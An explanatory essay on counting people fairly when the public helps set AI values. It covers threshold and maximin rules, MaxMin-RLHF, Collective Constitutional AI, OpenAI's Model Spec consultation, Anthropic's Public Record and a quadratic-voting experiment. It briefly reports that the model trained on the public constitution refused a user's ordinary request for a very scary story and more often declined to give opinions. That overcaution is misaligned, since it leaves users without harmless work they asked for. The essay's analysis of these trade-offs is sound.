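*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the method to statements of different lengths. It explains that without balance, a summary could give two opposite opinions equal space even if far more people held one of them. In the ten-principle example, balance rules out the list with eight principles for the smallest group. It also rules out the list with eight, one and one, because ten people in the group of 20 would have to accept a principle they don't approve. Only the list with seven, two and one remains, so adding balance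 to the guaranteed minimum turns it into proportional representation.

### Enough satisfaction

A group that gets one principle out of ten may still hate the other nine. The guaranteed minimum could instead apply to how satisfied people are with the whole result. Suppose 100 people rate two sets of principles from 0 to 10. Sixty people give set X a 9 and the other 40 give it a 2, while everyone gives set Y a 5.5.

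If $F$ is the sufficiency threshold and $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s rating of set $x$, a headcount rule picks the set for which the most people have $u_i(x) \ge F$. A shortfall rule picks the set with the smallest total distance below the threshold,

$$\sum_i \max(0,\; F - u_i(x)).$$

A third rule, maximin, has no threshold and picks the set whose lowest rating is highest.

| Rule | Set X | Set Y | Choice |
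|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 620 | 550 | X |
| Most people at 5 or above | 60 | 100 | Y |
| Most people at 6 or above | 60 | 0 | X |
| Smallest total shortfall below 5 | 120 | 0 | Y |
| Smallest total shortfall below 6 | 160 | 50 | Y |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 2 | 5.5 | Y |

The headcount rule switches to X as soon as the threshold passes 5.5, because it treats a person slightly below the threshold the same as someone with nothing. The shortfall rule keeps choosing Y until the threshold passes about 7.8. With a threshold of 10, the top of the scale, everyone's shortfall is 10 minus their rating, so minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising the sum of ratings. A developer who sets a very high threshold may therefore end up maximising the ordinary sum.

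The shortfall rule counts one person four points below the threshold the same as four people each one point below it. Some sufficientarians think people further below the threshold should have priority. One way to do this is to square each shortfall before adding them up, which makes the first case count as 16 and the second as 4.

Like the sum, all of these rules depend on comparable and honest ratings. Maximin is especially easy to manipulate. If one of the 60 people who prefer X rates Y at 0 instead of 5.5, the lowest rating of Y falls to 0 and X wins. That single false rating doesn't change the headcount or shortfall result at a threshold of 5, although both rules would choose X if all 60 lied.

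### Replacing ratings with ranks

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem of people scoring on different scales by comparing each possible policy with all the others. A policy specifies how likely an AI system is to take each action in each situation. It is $q$-quantile fair if every person likes it at least as much as a fraction $q$ of all possible policies. Whether someone usually gives high or low scores doesn't affect this comparison.

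They prove that there is always a policy with $q$ of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, however many people there are and whatever they want. The possible policies form a many-dimensional solid without dents or holes. According to a theorem by Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of such a solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each person, one such cut has all the policies she likes less than the central one on one side, so the central policy is at least as good for her as about 37% of all the policies.

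Suppose a chatbot can mix three responses, and each of three groups objects to a different one. If the chatbot gives each response a third of the time, every group prefers this to 4/9 of the possible mixtures, and no other mixture guarantees all three groups as much. But if a committee has to adopt a single rule, and each rule on its list is somebody's last choice, someone will get their last choice whichever rule it adopts.

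The policy at the centre is the same whatever people want, so Alamdari and colleagues look instead for the policy with the highest $q$. This is maximin with ranks instead of ratings. They also propose a headcount version, in which each person approves the policies she likes at least as much as, say, 80% of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins.

Another of their rules gives groups a veto in proportion to their size, so that roughly $x$% of the people can veto $x$% of the possible policies. The 20 people in a group of 1,000 could therefore block a policy only if they all preferred at least 98% of the alternatives to it. This might protect them from a chatbot that constantly mocked their religion, but probably not from 60 rules that each annoyed them a little.

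Alamdari and colleagues compared several rules in a simulation where inspectors could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. The simulated people cared about different warehouses. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well and higher when some do much better than others. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, the index was 0.44 under the highest-sum rule, 0.29 under ordinary maximin, and 0.02 under the highest-quantile rule.

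Maximin did badly because the simulated people measured their losses on different scales, so the person with the lowest number wasn't necessarily the worst off. The Borda count, which weights everyone equally and sets no floor, also scored 0.02, where lower is more equal. With ten people who had overlapping concerns, it scored 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the quantile rule and 0.21 for maximin. A developer worried about minorities may therefore gain more by replacing raw ratings with ranks than by adding a floor to ratings that aren't comparable.

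### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early attempt to train language models with maximin. Instead of fitting one reward model to everybody's choices, they sort people into groups with similar choices and fit a separate reward model $r_u$ to each group $u$. They then look for the version $\pi$ of the chatbot that maximises

$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(y)\right],$$

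with the usual penalty for drift. At each step, the training finds the group that is currently doing worst and adjusts the chatbot in its favour. Using groups rather than individuals stops one person who dislikes everything from deciding the outcome. But a group of 20 then matters as much as a group of 980, so this is a long way from equal weight per person. (Group-aware consensus, which scores a statement by its support in every opinion group, has a similar effect.)

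The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on simulated preferences about film reviews. The majority (80%) preferred positive reviews and the minority (20%) preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced reviews that were positive but long, while the maximin method produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the experiment didn't test what happens when groups want incompatible things.

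The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the human annotators. A single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when the two groups were the same size, but only 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare each trained chatbot's answers with those of the original Tulu model for three pairs of groups. By the standards of the smaller group in each pair, the maximin chatbot won 56–60% of the comparisons, while chatbots trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority won 45–46%. The larger groups also did slightly better with maximin.

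These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their separate reward models to an even mix of users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group. The chatbot trained with that model won 52–54% of the comparisons by the same groups' standards. Some of the remaining difference could be chance, since there were only 50 test prompts. Much of the improvement may therefore come from balancing the data, which a developer can do just by weighting it.

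### Are thresholds arbitrary?

Y won under a headcount rule when the threshold was 5, but X won when it was 6. Whoever sets the threshold may therefore decide the outcome, and critics of sufficientarianism often complain that the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

Timmer replies that a blurred boundary can still separate different things, as day differs from night even though there is no exact moment when one becomes the other. When it is unclear whether someone has enough, organisers can treat them as if they didn't. Timmer also argues that people can set a threshold through a fair democratic procedure, even if they can't derive the exact number from a theory of justice, as long as they can challenge it later. But if participants set it by majority vote, a persistent minority could lose that vote too, and the majority could choose a threshold low enough to suit itself.

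Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, describes two ways to justify a threshold. One is to find a reason that people can satisfy completely. For example, organisers have a reason to explain a question until a participant understands it, and once she does, that reason no longer supports further explanation. The other is to compare a reason that weakens as a person gets more of something with one that doesn't. Suppose the reason for letting a participant speak has a weight of 12 for the first minute, then 10, 8, 6 and 4 for the next four, while the reason for giving each minute to something else always has a weight of 5. She has enough after four minutes. A critic could reply that weighing the two reasons would lead to the same answer without the idea of "enough". Shields thinks that a principle of sufficiency describes the point where they cross.

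Both methods work better for voice than for satisfaction. Organisers can find out how long people need to read a question or explain an objection, and set the minimum accordingly. A satisfaction rating of 5 isn't tied to any such need. Organisers could ask people whether they can live with the result, but the answer may depend on how much each person is used to putting up with.

### Taking from people who already have too little

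A change from Y to X takes 3.5 points from each of 40 people and gives 3.5 points to each of the other 60. If the threshold is 6, all 100 people have too little under Y. Under a headcount rule, the change is still an improvement, because 60 people end up with enough. Critics object that such a rule can justify making badly off people even worse off merely to lift others over the threshold.

Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, argues that this is a problem only for views based solely on how many people have enough. Sufficientarians can instead aim to give people enough "or as close to enough as is possible". The shortfall rule does this, and it rules out the change from Y to X.

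The organisers with only ten extra votes to hand out faced a similar conflict over voice. Organisers can usually avoid that conflict by paying for more time or asking fewer questions. But a conflict over satisfaction can arise whenever people disagree about the rules, however much money the organisers have.

### Ignoring inequality above the threshold

Timmer quotes an example from Paula Casal in which a hospital gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a large donation of luxuries, which the administrators arbitrarily give to a few patients. Most people would think this unfair, but someone who believes that inequality doesn't matter once everyone has enough would have no objection.

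This objection clearly applies to voice. If everyone in a discussion about a chatbot has had five minutes to speak and the chair then gives her friends another hour, the others can complain even if five minutes was enough. It applies to satisfaction too. Suppose the threshold is 5 and everyone rates both of two sets of rules 6 or higher. The two sets then tie on headcount and on total shortfall, even if most people rate one of them 10. Organisers need another rule to break the tie.

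Shields agrees that indifference above the threshold is implausible, so he accepts the shift thesis but not the negative thesis. On his view, a developer could first require that everyone reach 5, then choose the set with the highest sum or the most equal scores. He deliberately doesn't say which principle should apply above the threshold, and Pierre-Etienne Vandamme has criticised him for this. Shields answers that sufficiency can be only one part of a theory of justice.

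### Giving too much priority to people below it

Knight thinks sufficientarians face a worse problem, even if they care about inequality above the threshold. Many of them give absolute priority to people below it. He sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever matters and describes four choices, in each of which absolute priority requires the second option.

| What the view neglects | First option | Second option |
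|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefits | 200 and 99 | 100 and 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Hard-working people at 200, reckless people at 99 | Hard-working people at 100, reckless people at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

In the first case, one person has to give up 100 units so that another can gain one. Sufficientarians can't defend this by pointing out that the second option is more equal, because on their view equality matters only after everyone has enough. The philosopher Roger Crisp replies that trivial benefits don't get absolute priority. Knight answers that the difference between a trivial and a non-trivial benefit can be tiny, so a slight increase in a benefit would take it from counting for almost nothing to outweighing everything above the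 threshold.

Sufficientarians may worry more about the second case, because a view that lets large numbers count could justify sacrificing one person to give minor pleasures to a crowd. In a well-known example, a man is suffering electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and helping him would make viewers miss the World Cup final. Most people think the station should help him. Knight agrees, but compares this with an airport that wants to replace a shabby terminal. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight thinks the airport may go ahead, and suspects that we react differently to the television case partly because we can picture the victim.

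Knight added the fourth case to the debate. A sufficientarian can't answer it by promising to deal with inequality once everyone has enough, because the person at 99 has to come first and the concern for equality never affects the choice.

Knight recommends weighted priority instead. Shields also rejects absolute priority, because he doesn't believe that relieving a tiny disadvantage matters more than any other benefit. The weight still has to be chosen carefully. In Knight's first case, if units below the threshold count 101 times as much as units above it, the first option is worth 20,199 and the second 20,200, so the weighted view chooses the second, as absolute priority does. With any weight below 100, it would choose the first.

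Organisers face this problem with voice when meeting a few people's minimum takes a lot from everyone else, as with the translation that would cut everyone else's discussion time. But guaranteeing voice usually takes little from others, and it has a natural limit, because a person needs only so much time to make a point. Satisfaction has no such limit, so absolute priority could make the developer choose a set of rules that everyone finds barely acceptable over one that a thousand people love and one person rates just below the threshold.

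Responsibility also matters less when people are guaranteed a voice. Someone who ignores a fair invitation has had the chance to be heard, so the organisers needn't keep chasing him. But if they guarantee everyone enough satisfaction, they may owe more to people who are unusually hard to please. A participant who would be satisfied only by a chatbot that followed his religion and insulted everyone else's could pull the rules in his direction, while someone with low expectations would get very little.

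There may be no result that satisfies everyone enough. If half the participants rate a rule 10 and its opposite 0, and the other half do the reverse, half will be completely dissatisfied whichever rule the developer adopts. The developer can still let all participants explain their views in writing and have someone read what they write.

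## How public-input exercises on AI values have counted people

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, ran one of the best-documented public exercises on AI values in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit. Anthropic used a statement to train a model only if it had strong support in every opinion group. This rule differed from a simple majority vote, and it did not guarantee that each group would get something it wanted. OpenAI's exercise in 2025 and Anthropic's much larger survey later that year counted people quite differently.

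The 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, used a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses them to judge which of two responses is better. Anthropic's staff had put together Claude's constitution themselves. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the method appealed to CIP because members of the public could help write the principles that steer a model.

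### Who took part and what they voted on

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues couldn't match them on race, because they relied on the company's demographic data.

To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this test, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues didn't expect the test to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But it's much easier to have heard of ChatGPT than to meet both conditions. Adults who took no interest in AI therefore had no say, although the model was meant to reflect the views of the US public.

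Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP's moderators cut the list to 275 statements using criteria set in advance. They removed duplicates and nonsense, but also proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

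The average participant cast about 34 votes, enough for only an eighth of the 275 statements. The average statement therefore received at most about 140 votes. If 20 participants had belonged to a small religious community, no more than three of them, on average, would have voted on each statement. So even if everyone had cast the same number of votes, they wouldn't have had an equal say on each statement.

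The organisers wrote 21 example statements, which may have influenced the outcome more than they expected. Huang and colleagues argued that the examples were unlikely to affect the result, since only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see them. But at least nine appear in the final constitution in almost the same words, including ones against torture, racism and threatening language. Participants might well have proposed similar principles without the examples.

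### How group-aware consensus works

Huang and colleagues ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, which measures how much support a statement has in every opinion group. Polis forms these groups by placing participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and dividing the map into clusters. It found two groups in this exercise.

For each group, the method estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together. The non-profit behind Polis sets out the details in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. It recommends adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, so that a group with no votes counts as evenly split. If $N_g$ members of group $g$ vote on a statement and $A_g$ of them agree, its score is

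$$\prod_g \frac{1+A_g}{2+N_g}.$$

A "pass" counts as a vote, so someone who is unsure lowers the score as much as someone who objects. The added numbers have little effect when hundreds of people vote, but a statement submitted late that gets only four votes from each of two groups scores 0.69 even if all eight people agree.

Suppose Polis divides 1,000 people into groups of 700 and 300, and everyone votes on four statements. Huang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.723.

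| Supporters among the 700 | Supporters among the 300 | All supporters | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 | 150 | 815 | 0.47 | No |
| 560 | 240 | 800 | 0.64 | No |
| 700 | 210 | 910 | 0.70 | No |
| 602 | 258 | 860 | 0.74 | Yes |

The statement with 815 supporters scores well below the one with 800 because only half of the smaller group agrees with it. A statement with 860 supporters passes even though one with 910 fails.

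Multiplying also gives each member of the smaller group more weight. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that 60 of 100 people support, in groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group agrees, or 42 and 18 people, the score (without the added 1s and 2s) is 0.36. The score is highest, at 0.43, when 30 supporters come from each group. The product therefore favors equal *numbers* of supporters from each group, even when the groups differ in size. Remesh, another online platform, scores a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group, so for a given number of supporters, the score is highest when the same *share* of each group agrees.

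### A floor of agreement and a veto

Each group's estimate is at most 1, so the product can reach the 0.723 cut-off only if every group's estimate is at least 0.723, or about 72% agreement. Most statements needed more than that, because two groups with equal agreement would each need 85%. The Computational Democracy Project says its measure favours options that 70–80% of every group supports. With two groups, such options would score 0.49–0.64 and fail.

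The organisers set this floor by matching the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not by deciding how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. If Anthropic's staff had written a shorter constitution, the public's statements would have needed more support to be included. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that there was no "true" reference point for the floor. The median score was 0.70, so slightly more than half of the statements fell below the floor.

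Group-aware consensus and an ordinary vote would probably have produced the same result for many statements, because the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points on the median statement. But requiring high agreement in every group also favours statements too vague to object to. The final constitution tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", instructions that participants who disagree about nearly everything could support.

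A floor in every group also gives every group a veto. In the example with groups of 700 and 300, 83 members of the smaller group can block a statement by not agreeing with it, even if the other 917 people support it. Blocking it from the larger group would take 192 members, so each member of the smaller group has about 2.3 times as much power to block statements.

An egalitarian might object to this, but the method is still anonymous in the social choice sense. Polis works out the groups from the votes, so if two people swapped all their answers, they would also swap groups and the result would stay the same. Organisers who use Remesh typically specify the groups in advance. In a peacebuilding exercise that Blair and colleagues mention, swapping an Israeli's answers with a Palestinian's could change a statement's score.

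A veto is much less useful to a group that wants a statement adopted. If all 300 members of the smaller group support a statement but only half of the larger group does, it scores 0.50. If Polis identified the groups of 70, 20 and 10 that each approved a different set of principles, group-aware consensus would reject every principle, whereas the proportional rule gave each group at least one.

Something similar happened in the real exercise, where participants split over two statements the organisers had written as examples. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty first. Neither had enough support across the two groups to be included in the constitution. The model still has to answer questions about such conflicts, so when groups veto each other's statements, its answers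 depend on what it learned elsewhere in training, and therefore on the developer's other choices.

### Groups that Polis doesn't find

Group-aware consensus protects only the groups that Polis identifies. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so a community of 20 among 1,000 people would probably end up inside a much larger one. Suppose the 20 are in the group of 300 and all oppose a rule that everyone else supports. The rule scores 0.93 and passes easily. If Polis instead put the 20 in a group of their own, any six of them could block it. Their protection therefore depends on how an algorithm divides the participants, even if nobody's opinions change.

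A statement's score can also fall without anyone changing their vote. If 90% of a group of 700 and 90% of a group of 300 agree with it, it scores 0.81. If Polis instead splits the 300 into three groups of 100, each with 90% agreement, the statement scores 0.64 and fails. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

Missing votes make the grouping less reliable. Blair and colleagues explain that Polis fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, and in the 2023 exercise about seven in eight votes were missing. To score a statement, they propose splitting participants by whether they approve each of the other statements in turn, calculating a score for each split, and averaging the scores. In their experiments on real votes, measures of this kind were significantly more robust to missing votes than Polis's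 method.

This would give a small community some weight whenever a statement divided it from everyone else. But if only 10 of 275 statements did so, those statements would make up less than 4% of the average. The community would have more influence in an exercise like the one with 60 rules about religion, where nearly every rule divides it from the majority.

Polis also leaves participants out of the grouping if they cast fewer than a minimum number of votes, usually seven, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls a "magic number". A sufficientarian would also use an absolute threshold like this one, but to identify people who need more help in taking part. On Polis, people below the threshold lose all influence on group-aware consensus.

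### From statements to a trained model

Staff then merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Participants never voted on the final wording. The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own.

Merging statements affects how much weight an idea carries, because an idea that appears in several principles will guide more of the judgments in training. Staff reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four, because some participants might have proposed an idea without seeing that others already had. When they announced the results, Huang and colleagues wrote that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and that they weren't sure they had made the right choice. They also gave a principle with a score of 0.73 as much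 weight as one with a score of 0.96.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. To find out whether such differences mattered, Huang and colleagues trained one small model with the public constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same.

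The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The improvement was especially large for disability, perhaps because of the public's interest in accessibility.

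Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but judged the one with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means raters preferred that model in about 53% of comparisons. The announcement said there was no significant difference, while the later paper called the gap "only just" significant.

A model can follow principles the public chose and still give answers that are less like the public's. In the test of political opinions, the public model's answers to survey questions were 2–3 percentage points less representative of US opinion, for both liberals and conservatives. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model refused more often to give an opinion, after the public had asked for objectivity.

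Even a single principle can affect what every user gets. The public constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary", and when staff asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused. The other model told one. (Staff picked prompts that they expected to bring out differences, so this doesn't show how often the models behaved differently.)

None of these tests measured how closely the model followed its constitution, or whether the participants were satisfied with it. Huang and colleagues decided not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their results can't show whether any such group had too little say.

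Both models were experiments, but Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, which it released in 2024.

### OpenAI and its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI later published the results of a fuller exercise in August 2025.

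For that exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, roughly a third of them living in the US. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria and wrote some of their own. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to cover different realistic opinions. This gave people a wider choice than a model's usual answers would, although OpenAI still decided which opinions to include.

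To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI pointed out that the ranker's earlier training had included data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

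An average of 80% could also hide a very dissatisfied group. If 980 participants agreed with the ranker 81% of the time and 20 agreed with it only 30% of the time, the average would still be about 80%.

OpenAI looked for improvements to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, an AI model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the participants' preferences and proposed changes, then used an AI model to check whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could notice things the automated method missed, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicidal thoughts.

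The automated method works somewhat like adding up everyone's ratings. It can accept a change that moves the Spec closer to most participants' views and further from those of a few. OpenAI's account of the exercise gives no minimum number of supporters for a proposal, weights for countries or groups, or minimum level of agreement within any group.

OpenAI staff made the final decisions. They distinguished clarifications from changes of principle, and were less willing to change the rules with the highest authority. They postponed some of the proposals they didn't adopt and set aside the rest on grounds of "principle or feasibility". OpenAI singled out two areas where it had not adopted changes, which appear from its reasons to be political persuasion and sexual content. It worried that a more permissive rule might allow large-scale, targeted political persuasion. It noted that participants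 had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

These concerns are reasonable, and people ranking responses to one prompt at a time had little reason to think about these wider effects. But political and sexual content were among the subjects on which participants most often disagreed with the Spec, so the public seems to have had the least influence where its views differed most from OpenAI's.

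OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left most disagreements to future research. It recognised that no single default would satisfy everyone, and suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. Having several defaults might help a persistent minority more than a better voting rule would. The 20 people who lost every vote on religion could have a chatbot that followed their customs, though that wouldn't change what other people's chatbots said about them.

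OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the ways of getting public feedback that the company is still investing in.

### A much larger survey, and a constitution written by staff

Anthropic (2026) published the results of a far larger survey, the first Anthropic Public Record, in June 2026. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the US in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, said which of 20 possible harms worried them, and answered questions about work, regulation and trust. The published results don't cover how a chatbot should respond to particular requests.

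YouGov aimed for about 1,000 respondents in most states and about 500 in a few small ones, then weighted the answers to match the population. This method combines a minimum sample for each group with equal weight for each person, as the developer could have done for its small religious community. Sampling small states more heavily made the national figures less precise, but their margin of error is still only 0.6 percentage points, about what 27,000 equally weighted people would give. The minimum was only a target, and Alaska ended up with 232 respondents, less than a quarter of the number planned for most states.

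Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, a lower share than for any other institution in the survey. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%, and 71% of people wanted the government involved. When a company asks for public input but keeps the final decision, people who don't trust it may doubt that they have enough say, however carefully it counts their answers.

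Anthropic didn't name any change to Claude or its constitution that resulted from the survey. It described some of its recent policy proposals, such as mandatory independent safety testing, as relevant to the findings, but didn't say the findings had led to them. The Public Record is therefore closer to opinion research than to an exercise that sets a chatbot's values.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's old constitution with a much longer document. Staff wrote it and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. This kind of review can give a few people a serious hearing, but it involves no vote and gives most of the public no say. Meanwhile, CIP has continued to consult the public in many countries about AI through its Global Dialogues series.

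### Minimums without a standard

None of the organisers' published accounts of the 2023 exercise, OpenAI's exercise or the Public Record specifies how much say is enough, or commits the organiser to giving everyone an equal say at every stage. Huang and colleagues came closest when they remarked on participants' equal ability to express their views, which they linked to Gabriel's argument that a fair process shouldn't give anyone an arbitrary advantage. But their aggregation rule made it easier for members of a smaller opinion group to block a statement.

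All three exercises set minimums, but a sufficientarian would want to know what each minimum was enough for. The 72% floor in the 2023 exercise was based on the length of Anthropic's constitution. YouGov's state targets had the clearer purpose of measuring opinion in each state, but the survey didn't promise people there any influence.

| | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | Anthropic Public Record (2025) |
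|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults who had read about and discussed AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the US |
| What they could do | Propose statements and vote on them | Rank responses, give reasons and write criteria | Answer a questionnaire |
| How their answers counted | Rates of agreement in two opinion groups, multiplied together | Agreement with the crowd's rankings, and a researcher's reading of people's preferences | Weighted to match the population |
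| Cut-off | A score of 0.723 | None published | None |
| Who decided what to adopt | The research team, which matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's staff, through internal review | Nobody, as there were no rules to adopt |
| Treatment of disagreement | Left out statements without strong support in both groups | Mostly left to future research | Reported as percentages |
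| What changed | An experimental model, and later one principle in Claude's constitution | Parts of the Model Spec | No change to a model or constitution announced |

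## Experiments with equal, unequal and minimal say

Each of these exercises counted people in only one way, so none can show how its participants would have reacted to a different method. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied how much voting power people had over an AI model's behaviour, then asked them what they thought of the vote.

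### One fifth of the people with 80% of the tokens

Sharma and colleagues recruited 114 US adults who used generative AI and paid them $30 each. On a platform called Inclusive.AI, participants told a chatbot what they thought of GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed the description in a group chat, and then had 48 hours to vote on four options: keep the model as it was, have it provide more specific facts, add a feedback system for users, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

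Participants voted by dividing tokens among the options. In two of the four randomly assigned groups, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, a fifth of the people held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of a product's early adopters. In each pair, one group used weighted voting, in which every token is a vote, and the other used quadratic voting, in which casting $k$ votes for an option takes $k^2$ tokens. The table shows the average percentage of their tokens that people gave each option, and how they rated the voting process from 1 to 5.

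| Group | People | Keep model | More facts | Feedback | Emotions | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8 | 43 | 15 | 26 | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 30 | 12 | 33 | 22 | 31 | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 12 | 39 | 19 | 29 | 3.96 |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 28 | 14 | 40 | 19 | 24 | 3.93 |

(The percentages for the first group add up to only 92, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent.)

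"More facts" came first in all four groups. Sharma and colleagues write that the early adopters influenced the outcomes in the unequal groups, where the gap between feedback and emotions was narrower. But these figures are averages of each person's own percentages, so someone with 16 times as many tokens as another participant counts no more. They therefore can't show whether the early adopters' extra tokens changed the result. The differences between groups come from what the people in each group happened to want, and with 30 people or fewer in a group, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

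### How quadratic voting reduces inequality

Suppose people in an unequal group have 100 tokens on average, with 400 for each member of the favoured fifth and 25 for everyone else, a ratio of 16 to 1. Under quadratic voting, putting $t$ tokens on one option gives it $\sqrt{t}$ votes, so a favoured person can cast 20 votes for one option and anyone else can cast 5, a ratio of 4 to 1. If 100 people each put all their tokens on a single option, the favoured 20 cast 400 votes in total and so do the other 80. The favoured fifth then has 50% of the votes, despite holding 80% of the tokens.

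The choice between weighted and quadratic voting can decide whether the others have any power. Imagine that a group of 30, six of them favoured, is choosing between two options. If the six split 4–2, weighted voting gives their preferred option a lead of 800 votes. The other 24 have only 600 votes between them, so they lose even if they all agree. Under quadratic voting the lead is only 40 votes, and the 24 can overturn it by splitting 17–7 the other way.

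Quadratic voting also lets people show which questions matter most to them. Suppose each of the 1,000 participants in the chatbot exercise has 60 tokens for the 60 rules about religion, and the 980 outsiders spend one on each rule. If the 20 members of the small religious community each spend all 60 on one rule, each casts about 7.7 votes and together they cast 155. That is enough to win even if the outsiders oppose them 567 to 413. Under weighted voting they would have 1,200 votes on that rule and could defeat all 980 outsiders. So quadratic voting gives the group a realistic chance on a rule it cares about without letting it dictate the result, but it doesn't guarantee the group anything, since the outsiders could concentrate their tokens too.

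### What participants thought of unequal power

The group with the highest mean rating, 4.17, had unequal tokens. Even if the six favoured people in that group had all given the maximum of 5, the other 24 would have averaged 3.96, slightly more than the quadratic group with equal tokens. In the weighted groups, inequality made almost no difference to ratings. Someone who thinks people are owed only enough say might welcome these results, because most people in the unequal groups seemed satisfied despite having far less power than the favoured few.

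But equal tokens raised participants' ratings of political equality by about 0.81 points on the five-point scale ($p<0.001$). When Sharma and colleagues allowed the effect to differ between the two voting methods, the coefficient for equal tokens was 0.75 ($p=0.019$), which is presumably the effect under weighted voting. They say in their abstract that quadratic voting reinforces perceptions of political equality, but these regression results measure the effect of equal tokens.

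The survey questions behind this result weren't about tokens. The 2024 version of *Aligning AI with Public Values* lists two statements under political equality: that wealthy individuals do not have more political influence than ordinary citizens, and that all ethnic and religious groups have equal rights and influence. Participants could have read these as statements about the vote or about the United States. The survey also asked people whether they had equal influence over the model regardless of their background, and whether voting power was equitable. Those questions would have been better tests of how they saw the tokens.

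Equal tokens and quadratic voting also seemed to reassure people that the vote wouldn't have unexpected outcomes. The coefficients were 0.40 for equal tokens ($p=0.038$) and 0.48 for quadratic voting ($p=0.013$), with an interaction of 1.15 ($p=0.002$). As the groups were of similar size, these figures imply that equal tokens raised this confidence by roughly one point under quadratic voting and lowered it slightly under weighted voting. The researchers measured about 20 attitudes, so they could expect one to differ at the 5% level by chance. Chance could therefore explain the 0.40 for equal tokens, though the result for political equality is too strong to dismiss this way.

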